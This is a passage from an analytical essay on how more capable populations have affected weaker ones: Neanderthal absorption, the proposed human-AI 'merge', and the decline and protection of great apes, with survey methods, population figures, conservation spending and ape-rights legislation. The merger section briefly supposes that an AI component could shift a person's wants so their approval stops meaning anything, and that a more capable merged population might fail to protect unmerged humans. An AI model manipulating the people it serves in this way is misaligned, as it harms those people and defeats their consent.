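Amadei and colleagues anticipate this objection. They suggest that any late individual we can recognise as a Neanderthal belonged to one of the rare isolated groups that modern humans had not joined. That could explain one or two such individuals, but each new genome makes it less convincing, unless nearly all the late Neanderthals we have found happen to come from isolated groups.

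The children of mixed couples may instead have grown up among modern humans, as Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest in one of the explanations they consider. This fits a different account of absorption. In Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*, Akey compares modern humans to waves slowly eroding a beach, and says they eventually outnumbered the Neanderthals and absorbed them into their own populations. The genomes of late Neanderthals don't contradict this account, because Neanderthals who joined modern humans would have left their DNA in modern human populations.

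Most Neanderthals were probably not absorbed. If the modern humans who mixed with them had between 5,000 and 30,000 breeding members, an early Neanderthal share of 6–10% of their ancestry equals the contribution of about 300 to 3,000 Neanderthals. Perhaps 5,000 to 70,000 Neanderthals were alive at any one time, and the mixing went on for up to 7,000 years. This rough calculation suggests that absorption played a minor part in the Neanderthals' disappearance, though it leaves out Neanderthals who joined modern human groups that later died out, as some in Europe did.

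### What absorption preserves

Suppose that modern humans had absorbed all the Neanderthals. Would the Neanderthals have survived?

Some Neanderthal genes survive, and by one measure they have done extremely well. About 7 billion people live outside sub-Saharan Africa, and 1–2% of their DNA is Neanderthal, which adds up to the equivalent of 70–140 million complete Neanderthal genomes. There is far more Neanderthal DNA in the world now than when Neanderthals were alive. But Neanderthals did not know that they had genes, so they cannot have wanted their genes to spread.

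Individual Neanderthals may have benefited more from absorption. Someone who left a starving band for a modern human camp may have lived longer there and raised children who would otherwise not have existed. Absorption can help children survive, which usually matters a great deal to their parents. A captive would have benefited much less.

The Neanderthals did not survive as a people with their own way of life. If they had languages, stories or rules about whom to marry, nobody can identify any trace of these today. A way of life can also outlast most of a population's genes, as in Reich's hypothesis about the origin of the Neanderthals. In his simulations, the few newcomers at the edge of the expansion have children with locals, who grow up in the newcomers' culture. Rapid population growth there then multiplies the local DNA.

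What Neanderthals wanted is the hardest to judge. They presumably wanted food, safety and healthy children, but we don't know whether they also cared about remaining a distinct people.

Suppose an island has 10,000 people with their own language, religion and laws. Settlers from a much larger country arrive over several centuries, and many islanders marry them. Nobody is killed or forced to do anything. Parents teach their children the settlers' language because it leads to better jobs, and eventually the last speaker of the island's language dies. A thousand years later, everyone in the country has 2% islander ancestry, and only historians know that the islanders existed.

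Many people would feel that something had been lost, even though no individual islander was wronged. Others would say that only individuals matter, so there is nothing to regret if every islander lived well and chose freely. Both sides would judge the case very differently if the settlers had taken the islanders' children by force, but the islanders' genetic share could still be 2%. If the islanders had instead had no children, but the settlers had taken up their language, kept their laws and finished the cathedral they had begun, that share would be zero, and many islanders might have preferred this outcome. The genetic share is therefore very weak evidence of whether things went well for the islanders by their own standards.

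### Merging with AI

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a merger between humans and machines is probably our best-case scenario. His argument resembles competitive exclusion. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better to have a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being. He thought the merger had already begun with phones and social media, and could go further through electrodes in the brain or simply close friendship with a chatbot. Without a merger, he feared, humans might serve only to start up digital intelligence and then fade away.

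Altman returned to the idea in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he expected the merger to happen slowly and at least some people to "plug in". In January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded to develop connections between brains and computers. Elon Musk has given similar reasons for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Barnett has also suggested that merging may be humanity's best long-run hope.

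Defenders of merging can fairly object to the comparison with Neanderthals. A Neanderthal who had children with a modern human remained a Neanderthal for life and passed only half their genes to each child. Someone who gradually adds AI to their mind might live through the whole change, keeping their memories, friendships and aims. Writing changed how people think and remember, but hardly anyone believes it replaced humanity with something else. People today can also discuss the terms of a merger in advance, which Neanderthals could not. And if the alternative is competing against far more capable machines, a merger could be the better option even if it doesn't preserve everything.

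This defence is strongest if the person's aims continue to guide the combined mind, but gradual change does not guarantee that. If each upgrade gives the AI part 2% of the decisions the person still makes, the formula from the dilution model shows that the person makes about 13% of the decisions after 100 upgrades. They might have agreed to every upgrade without ever agreeing to that result.

Transferring a decision is harmless if the AI part decides as the person would want. People already let navigation apps choose their routes without becoming less themselves. But an AI part that reliably acts on what a person wants is an aligned AI, so a merger that preserves human aims depends on solving the alignment problem before or during the merger. A close connection to the brain might help by giving the AI much better information about what the person wants. It might also make it easier for the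 AI to change what the person wants, in which case the person's later approval would be weak evidence that the merger had gone well.

Competition could also reshape merged minds. Modern humans lost much of their Neanderthal DNA because people with more of the harmful variants left fewer children. If merged minds compete for work or power, those that drop human traits that slow them down or use up resources may do better, and a reluctance to harm others could be one of those traits. Merged minds might be able to prevent this by agreeing on limits, which has no equivalent in natural selection, but they would have to enforce those limits.

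A merger would also leave out anyone who refused it or could not afford it. Altman expects many people to keep living much as they do now. They would share the world with a more capable population descended partly from humans, and whether that population protected them would depend on how much it cared about relatives who had not merged.

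## How human activity reduced the great apes

Biologists have followed the decline of the great apes as it happened, so the evidence is much better than for the Neanderthals. But the published numbers are less precise than they appear, because surveyors rarely count the apes themselves.

### Counting apes by their nests

Great apes build a fresh nest of branches or plants most nights. Surveyors walk straight lines through the forest, count the nests they see and convert them into apes:

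D = n/(2wL × r × t)

D is the number of apes per square kilometre, n the number of nests seen, L the distance walked, and w the distance to either side within which surveyors can reliably see nests. An ape builds r nests a day, and each nest lasts t days before it rots away.

Suppose surveyors walk 10 km and see 30 nests within 15 metres on either side. They have searched 0.3 square kilometres, so the density is 100 nests per square kilometre. If each ape builds one nest a day and nests last 100 days, there is one ape per square kilometre. If nests really last 125 days, there are only 0.8 apes per square kilometre. If an error like this is the same in every survey, it distorts the total much more than the trend. Infants sleep in their mothers' nests, so most totals leave them out.

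Surveyors also have to estimate how many apes live in forest they never visited. Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018), in *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, combined 61,000 person-days of surveys at 59 sites in five African countries. They used forest height, roads, hunting and other conditions to predict ape numbers between those sites. They estimated about 362,000 western lowland gorillas, compared with earlier estimates of 150,000 to 250,000. Their total was higher because earlier estimates had left out the land between survey sites, not because the population had grown.

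The latest range-wide figures for some apes are very old. *Apes Overview* (2015) gives two estimates for bonobos, from 1997 and 2001, and notes that surveyors had covered only 30% of the species' historic range. Indonesia's forestry ministry announced the newest figures in July 2026, according to Antara News' *Forestry Ministry reports 11,694 Sumatran orangutans in survey* (2026). *Abundance Annex*, a compilation of ape surveys, gives ranges for the rarer gorillas. The chimpanzee figures come from Strindberg and colleagues and from two studies of particular reserves, *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* and *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park*. The figure for Borneo comes from the forestry research centre CIFOR (2018).

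The second-to-last column gives each ape's status on the Red List, where the International Union for Conservation of Nature ranks species by extinction risk. "Critically Endangered" is the highest-risk category for a species that still lives in the wild, and "Endangered" is one step below.

| Ape | Latest estimate | Red List status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 361,919 in 2013 (95% interval 302,973–460,093) | Critically Endangered | Strindberg and colleagues |
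| Cross River gorilla | Up to 50 at each of nine sites | Critically Endangered | *Abundance Annex* |
| Grauer's gorilla | 5,001–10,000 in 2011–2019 | Critically Endangered | *Abundance Annex* |
| Mountain gorilla | 802–1,500 in 2015–2018 | Endangered | *Abundance Annex* |
| Western chimpanzee | 52,800 | Critically Endangered | *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* |
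| Central chimpanzee | 128,760 in 2013 (95% interval 114,208–317,039) | Endangered | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Eastern chimpanzee | 181,000–256,000 | Endangered | *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* |
| Nigeria–Cameroon chimpanzee | 6,000–9,000 | Endangered | *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* |
| Bonobo | 29,500–50,000, from 1997 and 2001 | Endangered | *Apes Overview* |
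| Bornean orangutan | About 70,000 in 2015 | Critically Endangered | CIFOR |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 in 2021–2023 | Critically Endangered | Antara News |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 in 2021–2023 | Critically Endangered | Antara News |

A 2018 status report for the wildlife trade treaty CITES found that 13 of the 14 great ape subspecies were declining, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018*. The exception was the mountain gorilla.

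### The best-measured declines

Strindberg and colleagues estimate that western lowland gorillas fell from 449,300 in 2005 to 361,919 in 2013, or by about 2.7% a year. That may sound slow, but the losses compound. If the population starts at N₀, the number left after t years is:

N = N₀ × 0.973ᵗ

Half the gorillas are gone after about 25 years, and 80% after about 59 years, less than three gorilla generations. The formula assumes that the population loses the same share every year, so the annual loss falls from about 9,800 gorillas in the first year to about 4,900 after 25 years. If the loss stayed at 9,800 a year, perhaps because buyers paid more for meat as it became scarcer, the last gorilla would die after 37 years.

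*African great ape populations by range country, 2000 and most recent estimates* states that these gorillas had probably declined by another 13% by the end of 2018. A decline of 2.7% a year over five years comes to 13%, so this figure looks extrapolated from the earlier trend rather than based on a new survey.

Grauer's gorillas live only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Conservationists estimated that their population fell from 16,900 in 1994 to 3,800 in 2015, a loss of 77%. The newer range in the table implies a loss of 41–70% from the same starting point. Gorillas breed too slowly for the population to have grown from 3,800 to the newer range in the time between the estimates, so 3,800 was probably too low.

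Western chimpanzees declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, and have disappeared from three of the eleven countries where they used to live. That rate of decline halves a population roughly every ten years. The chimpanzees' range shrank by only 20% over the same period, so most of the decline happened in places where some chimpanzees remain.

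Orangutans on Borneo also declined steeply. *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans* (Voigt, Wich and colleagues, 2018) combined field surveys from 1999 to 2015 with satellite data on changes in land use. The surveyors recorded 36,555 nests, according to The Leakey Foundation's *In 16 years Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans*. Valley News reports that they saw 22 nests per kilometre at the start and 10 at the end. From these data, the team estimated that Borneo lost 148,500 orangutans in 16 years.

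The decline in orangutans is more certain than its size. CIFOR reported that half the population had disappeared and that 70,000 were left, but these figures don't fit a loss of 148,500. If that were half the population, another 148,500 would have remained. If only 70,000 remained, the loss would have been 68%. The fall in nests suggests a loss of 55%. Orangutans give birth only once every six to nine years, so any of these losses would be a disaster for them.

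"Collapse" fairly describes what happened to Borneo's orangutans and to western chimpanzees, but not to every ape. Strindberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in central chimpanzee numbers between 2005 and 2013, although they think some decline is likely. *Abundance Annex* lists more than 50,000 western lowland gorillas in Ngombe, a Congolese logging concession, and classes them as stable. In Ulu Sungai Menyang, a conservation area in Malaysian Borneo, estimated orangutan numbers rose from 115 to 167 in about a decade, according to The Star's *Orangutan population improving at Sungai Menyang Special Conservation Area, says WWF-Malaysia* (2026).

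That last increase, 3.8% a year, is probably not all due to births. If a third of the orangutans are adult females and each gives birth every seven years, births add less than 5% a year, so they could account for the whole increase only if very few orangutans died. Some may have moved in from elsewhere, or the two surveys may not be fully comparable.

### The 2025 storm in Sumatra

Tapanuli orangutans, the rarest great ape species, live only in the Batang Toru forests of northern Sumatra. Before Cyclone Senyar struck in late November 2025, they already occupied only 2–5% of their historical range, according to Inside Climate News' *Sumatra's Deadly Floods May Have Pushed a Rare Ape Closer*. The cyclone dropped 564 mm of rain in six days on the West Block, the largest part of their remaining habitat.

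*Extreme rainfall further endangers the world's rarest great ape* (Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite images from before and after the storm and found over 50,000 scars from landslides and floods. The scars covered an estimated 8,303 ± 1,760 hectares, or 11.7% of the area. This was more forest than all of Batang Toru lost to deforestation between 2000 and 2023, according to the University of Queensland's *Multiple threats endanger the world's rarest great ape*.

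The team then overlaid the landslide scars on a map of orangutan density and calculated that about 58 orangutans (range 18 to 120) had been living in the destroyed areas. It assumed that all of them died, because the slopes gave way too suddenly for them to escape. This is a worst case for deaths from the landslides themselves, and the media have reported only one dead orangutan. But the estimate leaves out any that starved afterwards, and nobody will know the real toll until surveyors search the area on foot.

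Earlier research had concluded that the species would go extinct if it kept losing more than an extra 1% of its population each year. A loss of 58 apes would be about 8% of the ministry's figure of 716, equal to about eight years of losses at that 1% rate in less than a week.

The ministry's figure does not include any deaths in the late-2025 storm, because its surveys ended in 2023. *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says* (Gunawan, 2026) reports that the deputy forestry minister blamed the decline on fragmented habitat and on disasters such as the late-2025 floods, but those floods came too late to have caused the decline the surveys measured.

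Climate change probably made the storm worse. Meijaard and colleagues cite a study that linked global warming to a 9–50% increase in extreme rainfall in the region, though its data sets disagreed widely. The drivers and power companies whose emissions contributed to the warming were not thinking about orangutans, and most had probably never heard of this species.

### Why the apes died, and whether anyone intended it

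The main causes of the apes' decline include deliberate killing, deaths that people accept as a result of pursuing something else, and harm by people who do not notice the apes.

Hunters kill apes deliberately, usually for their meat. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* estimates that people kill several thousand Bornean orangutans a year and eat about half of them. Bower's *In Borneo, hunting emerges as a key threat to endangered orangutans* reports that people kill others for raiding crops. Traders also sell infants as pets, and hunters usually kill the mother to get the infant.

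On Borneo, killing may have reduced orangutan numbers more than forest clearing did. Voigt and colleagues found the steepest declines where companies had cleared the land, but most of the lost orangutans had lived in forest that was still standing. A lower rate of decline can produce a greater loss if the population is much larger. For example, an 80% decline among 5,000 orangutans in cleared forest would be a loss of 4,000, while a 40% decline among 100,000 in standing forest would be a loss of 40,000. The team inferred that hunting was responsible partly because the trees were still there, which is indirect evidence. But Borneo lost 148,500 orangutans in 16 years, or about 9,300 a year, and several thousand killings a year would account for much of that.

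In Africa, Strindberg and colleagues could separate the effect of hunters from the effect of the roads they use. At sites without guards, their model predicts 55% more gorilla nests 25 km from a road than half a kilometre from one. At sites with guards, gorillas were more common near roads, where gaps in the canopy let in light that helps the plants gorillas eat grow well. Roads therefore seem to harm gorillas mainly by letting hunters in. Governments and companies may post guards where gorillas are already plentiful, but that would not explain why gorillas avoid roads only at unguarded sites.

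Gorillas' defences work badly against guns. They live in stable groups of about ten, and the adult male puts himself in danger to protect the others, so a hunter can kill several at once. Chimpanzees scatter and hide. Strindberg and colleagues think this difference helps explain why gorillas declined faster. They also trace much of the hunting to towns, where people like the taste of wild meat and pay extra for it. People in cities can eat gorilla meat without being hostile to gorillas or ever seeing a live one.

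Forest clearance is different because nobody involved needs the apes to die. Between 1973 and 2010, Borneo lost 39% of its rainforest, including 98,730 square kilometres of prime orangutan habitat. Planters cleared it to grow crops, and would have done the same if no orangutans had lived there. But by now they and the governments that license them know that orangutans live there, and they accept the harm. Fires in the island's forests and peatlands add to the harm. In *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk*, Hanung (2026) reported in October that haze from these fires was choking orangutans in Indonesian Borneo.

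Clearing forest also leads people to kill orangutans. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* cites research showing that people kill more orangutans in conflicts close to newly cleared plantations. An orangutan that has lost its fruit trees may eat a farmer's crop instead, and the farmer then has a reason to shoot it. Harm that the plantation company accepted as a side effect can therefore lead someone else to kill orangutans deliberately.

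Similarly, a mine may destroy only a small patch of forest, but CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2025) describes how roads to such projects bring in workers and settlers, and with them a commercial trade in wild meat and new diseases. The mining company can foresee the loss of trees, and often has to assess it before getting a loan, but it can more easily overlook the wild meat its workers eat. More than a tenth of western chimpanzees live in areas where governments or companies plan large infrastructure projects.

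Disease is the weakest evidence about how humans treat apes, because nobody gave them Ebola on purpose and they can catch it without human involvement. The worst outbreaks killed 90–95% of the apes in the affected areas. *More gorillas and chimpanzees living in Central Africa's forests than thought* (Cannon, 2018) cites a 2006 paper's estimate that one outbreak killed 5,000 gorillas. Strindberg and colleagues' model predicts 75% fewer gorilla nests in places that had an outbreak, which make up about 8% of the subspecies' range. They found no clear sign of recovery there. Full recovery could take 75 to 131 years even without poaching, so hunting can make the losses permanent.

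War has most obviously affected Grauer's gorillas, which live in eastern Congo, where armed groups have fought repeatedly since the 1990s. Fighters and miners hunted for food in forests where park rangers could no longer work safely. The armed groups were fighting over land, minerals and power, and the gorillas were in the way or were food. The number of gorillas that died because of the war is hard to estimate, since the fighting kept survey teams out.

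### From a biscuit to a Bornean forest

People who pay for palm oil can be far removed from the harm its production does to orangutans. Suppose a European biscuit maker buys palm oil because it is a cheap fat that stays solid at room temperature. Its refiner gets crude oil from many mills, and each mill presses fruit from many plantations. By the time the oil reaches the factory, oil from a plantation that replaced orangutan forest has mixed with oil from land that farmers cleared a century ago. Unless someone has kept records along the whole chain, neither the biscuit maker nor its customers can tell where the oil came from.

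Extra demand for palm oil still encourages forest clearance, because it raises the price and gives companies that hold licences to plant oil palms more reason to use them. *Densities of Bornean orang‐utans (Pongo pygmaeus morio) in heavily degraded forest* describes clearance for oil palm as particularly extensive over the two decades before the study. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* found that oil palm concessions covered 19% of the Bornean orangutan's range. Clearing all of these, the timber plantation concessions, and the land outside any concession or reserve would remove about half of the range.

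Contractors then fell the trees and burn or remove what is left. A female orangutan needs a home range of roughly 500 to 850 hectares. Some orangutans that lose their home range die, whether they crowd into the remaining forest, where other orangutans already live, or stay near the plantation and eat young palms.

In this chain, the customer wants a biscuit, the manufacturer wants a low price, and the planter wants a crop. None of them has to dislike orangutans. Each purchase has such a small effect that even a customer who cares about orangutans can reasonably think one packet makes no difference, although millions of packets together do.

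### Affection, intelligence and timing

People kill and displace great apes even though every country with wild populations protects them by law. Affection for apes is also widespread, and orangutans are conservation icons. The apes' decline is therefore strong evidence that sympathy for a related species is not enough to keep it safe. The sympathy may be real, but the people who admire orangutans are mostly not the ones who decide what happens to a particular forest, and some of those who do decide are poor. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* notes that villagers tend to hunt more when the forest around them shrinks and farming brings in less money. What planters and hungry villagers would lose by sparing apes matters as much as how they feel about them.

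It is harder to show that human intelligence caused the decline. Modern humans have shared Africa with chimpanzees and gorillas for some 300,000 years, yet the steepest measured losses all date from the past few decades, when human brains did not change. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* cites genetic evidence that orangutans in Sabah, a state on Borneo, declined at least tenfold, most likely within the last one or two centuries. Hardly anyone lived in the island's swamp forests until the 19th century, when traders began to extract timber and other products, and the study suggests that hunters followed.

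The same study reports that the places where orangutans live in Sabah today are strongly related to where hunter-gatherers lived, so small groups with simple weapons may have wiped out the apes, though only over a limited area. Clearing a third of Borneo's rainforest in a few decades required chainsaws, roads, bank loans and buyers on other continents.

Human population growth matters too. In the part of Africa that Strindberg and colleagues studied, the number of people was growing by 2.7% a year, the same rate at which gorillas were declining. At those rates, the human population would double and the gorilla population would halve in about 25 years.

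All of this counts as capability in the broad sense used here, so the apes' decline supports the claim that a much more capable party can ruin a weaker one without meaning to. It gives little support to the claim that greater intelligence alone is enough, because humans were more intelligent than the other apes for most of their shared history and the apes survived.

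## Where humans protect great apes, and at what cost

Mountain gorillas are the exception to the general decline of the great apes. They live in two small forests surrounded by dense farmland. One is on the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the other is in Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park. According to Euronews' *Victory for conservationists as rare mountain gorilla population rises* (2018), the primatologist Dian Fossey, who began studying the Virunga gorillas in 1967, thought they might be extinct by 2000.

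### How mountain gorillas recovered

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Virunga population fell from 275 in the early 1970s to 254 in 1981, then rose to 380 by 2003. By 2015–16 it had passed 600, according to the December 2025 issue of Gorilla Journal. The latest complete total for both mountain gorilla forests is 1,063, from censuses in 2015 and 2018. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports that a new census shows further growth, but the final count is not out yet.

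Robbins and colleagues could compare two levels of protection in the same forest. Every Virunga gorilla benefited from "conventional conservation", such as ranger patrols and projects with local communities. The parks had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average, and the staff removed more than 1,500 snares a year. About 70% of the gorillas were "habituated", meaning that researchers or guides had got them used to people. These gorillas also received "extreme conservation", in which staff eventually accompanied each group throughout the day and vets treated life-threatening injuries and illnesses.

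Between 1967 and 2008, the number of habituated gorillas grew by 4.1% a year, after the team allowed for gorillas that moved between habituated and unhabituated groups. The number of unhabituated gorillas fell by 0.7% a year. At those rates, 100 habituated gorillas would become about 223 in 20 years, and 100 unhabituated gorillas would become about 87.

Vets intervened 112 times, including 42 times for snare wounds, and all but one of the snared gorillas survived. To find out how much this mattered, the team recalculated the growth rate as if every treated gorilla had died, and got 2.2%. Veterinary care therefore explains at most this share of the gap between the two kinds of group:

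(4.1 − 2.2)/(4.1 + 0.7) ≈ 40%

The team thinks the rest came mainly from the daily guards, who kept poachers away. Nobody chose at random which gorillas to habituate, so another difference between the groups could have contributed. But they found that food supply, group size and chance explained little, and the habituated gorillas did better in all five intervals between censuses.

This is strong evidence that determined people can rescue a close relative that has no power over them, but also that a rescue can take a great deal of effort. Gorillas that received only conventional protection kept declining, though more slowly, even with 20 times the usual number of staff.

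Growth has since slowed in the area where Fossey worked. *Gorilla Journal* reports that large groups there began to split in 2006, which tripled the number of groups in the same space. Groups now meet and fight more often, and the rate at which males kill infants has risen 4.5-fold. A researcher estimated in the 1990s that the Virungas could support about 600 gorillas, so the forest may be filling up, although gorilla numbers have recently begun to rise in other parts of it.

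The recovery is also incomplete. The International Union for Conservation of Nature now scores how close a species is to living in healthy numbers across its original range, and Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports a score of 25% for mountain gorillas. According to the assessment, mountain gorillas could quickly lose their recent gains if people stopped protecting them.

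### The end of invasive research

Several countries have stopped scientists from using great apes in harmful experiments. Britain stopped licensing such research in 1997. A 1999 New Zealand law allows research on a great ape only if it benefits that ape or its species. The European Union agreed in 2010 to a ban that took effect in 2013. Lawmakers mostly argued that apes' mental lives are too similar to those of humans for such experiments to be ethical.

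In the United States, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded in 2011 that most research on chimpanzees was unnecessary because scientists had other ways to answer the same questions. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, decided to retire most of its chimpanzees but keep 50 in reserve. It gave up the reserve in 2015, the same year the government extended endangered-species protection to captive chimpanzees.

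These decisions ended a great deal of suffering, and the chimpanzees could not have forced anyone to make them. How much people gave up is less clear. By 2011 the American committee could find few experiments that still needed chimpanzees, so ending them did little to hold back medicine. The European ban lets a country ask to use apes if a dangerous new disease breaks out among humans. Lawmakers accepted some loss for the sake of apes, but kept a way to allow the research again if the loss became large.

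### Apes in court and in parliament

A few people want apes to have legal rights. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri founded the Great Ape Project, which campaigns for apes' rights to life, individual liberty and freedom from torture. Lawyers have since gone to court for particular apes, usually by petitioning for habeas corpus, which lets a prisoner challenge unlawful detention.

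Legal efforts to win rights for great apes have had the most success in Argentina. In 2015 a Buenos Aires judge ruled that Sandra, an orangutan in the city's zoo, was a non-human person with rights, and Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo, and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil.

American courts have refused to go as far. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, sued in New York on behalf of a chimpanzee called Tommy. An appeals court rejected the case in 2014 because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Critics pointed out that babies cannot bear duties either. New York's highest court declined to hear the case in 2018, though one of its judges wrote separately that a chimpanzee is plainly not just a thing. In 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against the same group in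 a case about seven chimpanzees at a private zoo.

Spain came closest to giving apes rights by statute. A parliamentary committee backed the idea in 2008, and a 2023 animal welfare law required the government to present a great ape bill within three months of the law taking effect. The government missed the deadline. It told the lower house of parliament that it had held a public consultation in July 2024 and was still working on a draft. *Spain advances pioneering 'Jane Goodall Law' to grant rights to Great Apes* (AnimaNaturalis, 2025) reports that the ministry responsible announced a "Jane Goodall Law" in October 2025.

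The left-wing party Podemos then put forward its own bill, the *Proposición de Ley de grandes simios* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), which parliament published in May 2026. The bill recognises a right for great apes to live free in the wild and bans trade, breeding in captivity and use in entertainment. It allows only non-invasive research that aims to improve the lives of captive apes. It defines the apes' rights through duties and prohibitions on people, and states that these rights are not equivalent to human rights.

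The bill lapsed when the government called an early election for 29 November 2026, according to Qué!'s *El adelanto electoral del 29N tumba la agenda verde* (2026). Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) reports that more than 300 pending measures fell at the same time, so the bill's failure doesn't show that Spanish politicians were hostile to apes, but it does show that apes were a low priority. Spain has no wild apes and no loggers or planters who would lose land to them, yet it still had no great ape law 18 years after the committee's vote.

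### What people spend on orangutans

The fullest accounts of ape conservation are for orangutans. *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans* (Santika, Sherman and colleagues, 2022) adds up what governments, charities, companies and communities spent on orangutan conservation between 2000 and 2019 in Sumatra, Kalimantan (the Indonesian part of Borneo) and the Malaysian state of Sabah. The total was $870 million, or $1.16 billion after adjusting for inflation. Annual spending rose from an average of $26 million in 2000–2005 to $67 million in 2015–2019.

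To estimate what the money had achieved, the team then used survey data to model where orangutans lived. One predictor was the distance to the nearest conservation project, and the team compared this model with a version without the projects.

| Region | Annual spending per km² of habitat | Orangutans per 25 km², start and end of the period | Most cost-effective activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalimantan | $85 | 17.4 → 13.8 | Protecting habitat |
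| Sabah | $676 | 13.9 → 11.4 | Public outreach |
| Sumatra | $272 | 10.3 → 8.7 | Patrols |

Protecting habitat gave the best return overall. In Kalimantan, spending $10,000 a year on it was associated with about 7.4 more orangutans in a 25 km² block than the model predicts without the spending, or roughly $1,350 per orangutan per year. Catching orangutans and moving them elsewhere was the most expensive activity there, and many of the animals die. Julie Sherman, one of the researchers, says in University of Kent's *One billion dollars insufficient to halt orangutan decline* (2022) that protecting wild orangutans is much cheaper than restoring a population afterwards.

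These estimates are rough because the model treats every project near a given place as equally important, and its figures for what would have happened without the projects are guesses. Sabah spent eight times as much per square kilometre as Kalimantan, but its orangutans declined almost as fast. That could mean much of the money was wasted, or that Sabah's orangutans were still declining because of forest cleared before 2000.

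Orangutans declined in all three regions anyway. Erik Meijaard, who worked on the study, says in Orangutan Republik's *How many orangutans does $1 billion save* (2022) that people invested a billion dollars and still lost 100,000 orangutans. The spending presumably prevented some deaths, but it was far too small to offset the damage other people were doing to the forest.

It is possible to work out roughly how much of the world's income went to this cause:

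1. Spending of $870 million over 20 years is $43.5 million a year.
2. World output rose from about $34 trillion in 2000 to about $88 trillion in 2019, and averaged roughly $62 trillion a year.
3. $43.5 million ÷ $62 trillion ≈ 0.0000007, or 0.00007%.

Both amounts are in the prices of the time, so the calculation uses $870 million rather than the inflation-adjusted total. The result is about 70 cents per million dollars, which would be three and a half cents a year for someone who earns $50,000.

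This figure leaves out some large costs, above all the value of the land for other uses. Sabah's government increased its protected areas from 12% to nearly 30% of the state. In 2007, *The Costs of Exclusion* put about 60% of Sabah's orangutans outside protected areas, but by 2020 more than 70% lived inside them. This expansion may have been the most important thing done for orangutans in those 20 years, but it hardly appears in the accounts because the government did not have to buy the land.

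The new reserves cover about 13,000 square kilometres. If planters could have grown oil palms on a tenth of that, at a profit of $500 per hectare a year, Sabah would be giving up $65 million a year, about as much as the recorded spending on orangutans in 2015–2019. Reserves also protect rivers, timber and other wildlife, so only part of that loss would be a sacrifice for orangutans. The total excludes Sarawak, the other Malaysian state with orangutans, and the crops that farmers lose to them. Even if the true cost were ten times the recorded spending, it would come to $7 in every million.

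No comparable total exists for the African apes. Two large donors, the Arcus Foundation and the United States Fish and Wildlife Service, gave about $18 million for ape conservation and research in the 2019 financial year, according to *A Severe Lack of Evidence Limits Effective Conservation of the World's Primates*. Relying on a few donors is risky because any of them can withdraw for reasons unrelated to apes. The US government made deep cuts to foreign aid in 2025. Surveys of most ape populations are years apart, so it is too early to tell whether the cuts have changed ape numbers.

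### When people protect apes

Money from rich countries made much of this protection possible. Tourism and charities pay for most of the staff who guard the Virunga gorillas. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million, or roughly $400 each. Uganda shares some of its tourism income with people who live near the parks, and a Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua that this makes them less likely to see gorillas as a threat.

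Tourism gives people a reason to protect gorillas even if they don't care about them. Robbins and colleagues think that the Virunga gorillas survived the region's wars relatively well partly because all sides recognised how much money the gorillas could bring in. People there also don't traditionally eat gorillas. Militias still shot 15 habituated gorillas, but other gorilla populations suffered far worse. Tourists presumably come because they are fond of gorillas, and their money gives others an interest in keeping the animals alive. This can be very effective, but only while visitors keep coming.

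A few advocates often started the efforts to protect great apes. Fossey made the Virunga gorillas famous, and Wise's organisation brought most of the American court cases. They needed public sympathy to succeed, but it might have achieved very little if nobody had organised it. An ape species that never attracts such an advocate could be much worse off, even if people are just as capable of caring about it.

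The small number of mountain gorillas also made it easier to protect them this closely. Robbins and colleagues note that intensive protection is most practical for a small population that lives on the ground and is easy to find. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, or at least 225 across their 450 square kilometres, for nearly 400 gorillas. The same ratio of staff to gorillas would require over 200,000 people for the 362,000 or so western lowland gorillas.

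The people harmed by this protection are often poor. Up to 820 people per square kilometre live around the Virungas, and many depend on subsistence farming but cannot farm the protected forest. The harm has been much worse in Kahuzi-Biega National Park in eastern Congo, which protects Grauer's gorillas. The government expelled the indigenous Batwa from the forest in the 1970s, and some of them returned in 2018. *Gorilla Journal* reports that guards and soldiers committed human rights abuses in operations against them. Some Batwa chiefs sold access to the park's timber and charcoal, and armed Batwa attacked a patrol post in 2019, killing a guard. The researchers who studied the conflict regard the Batwa and the guards as both victims and perpetrators.

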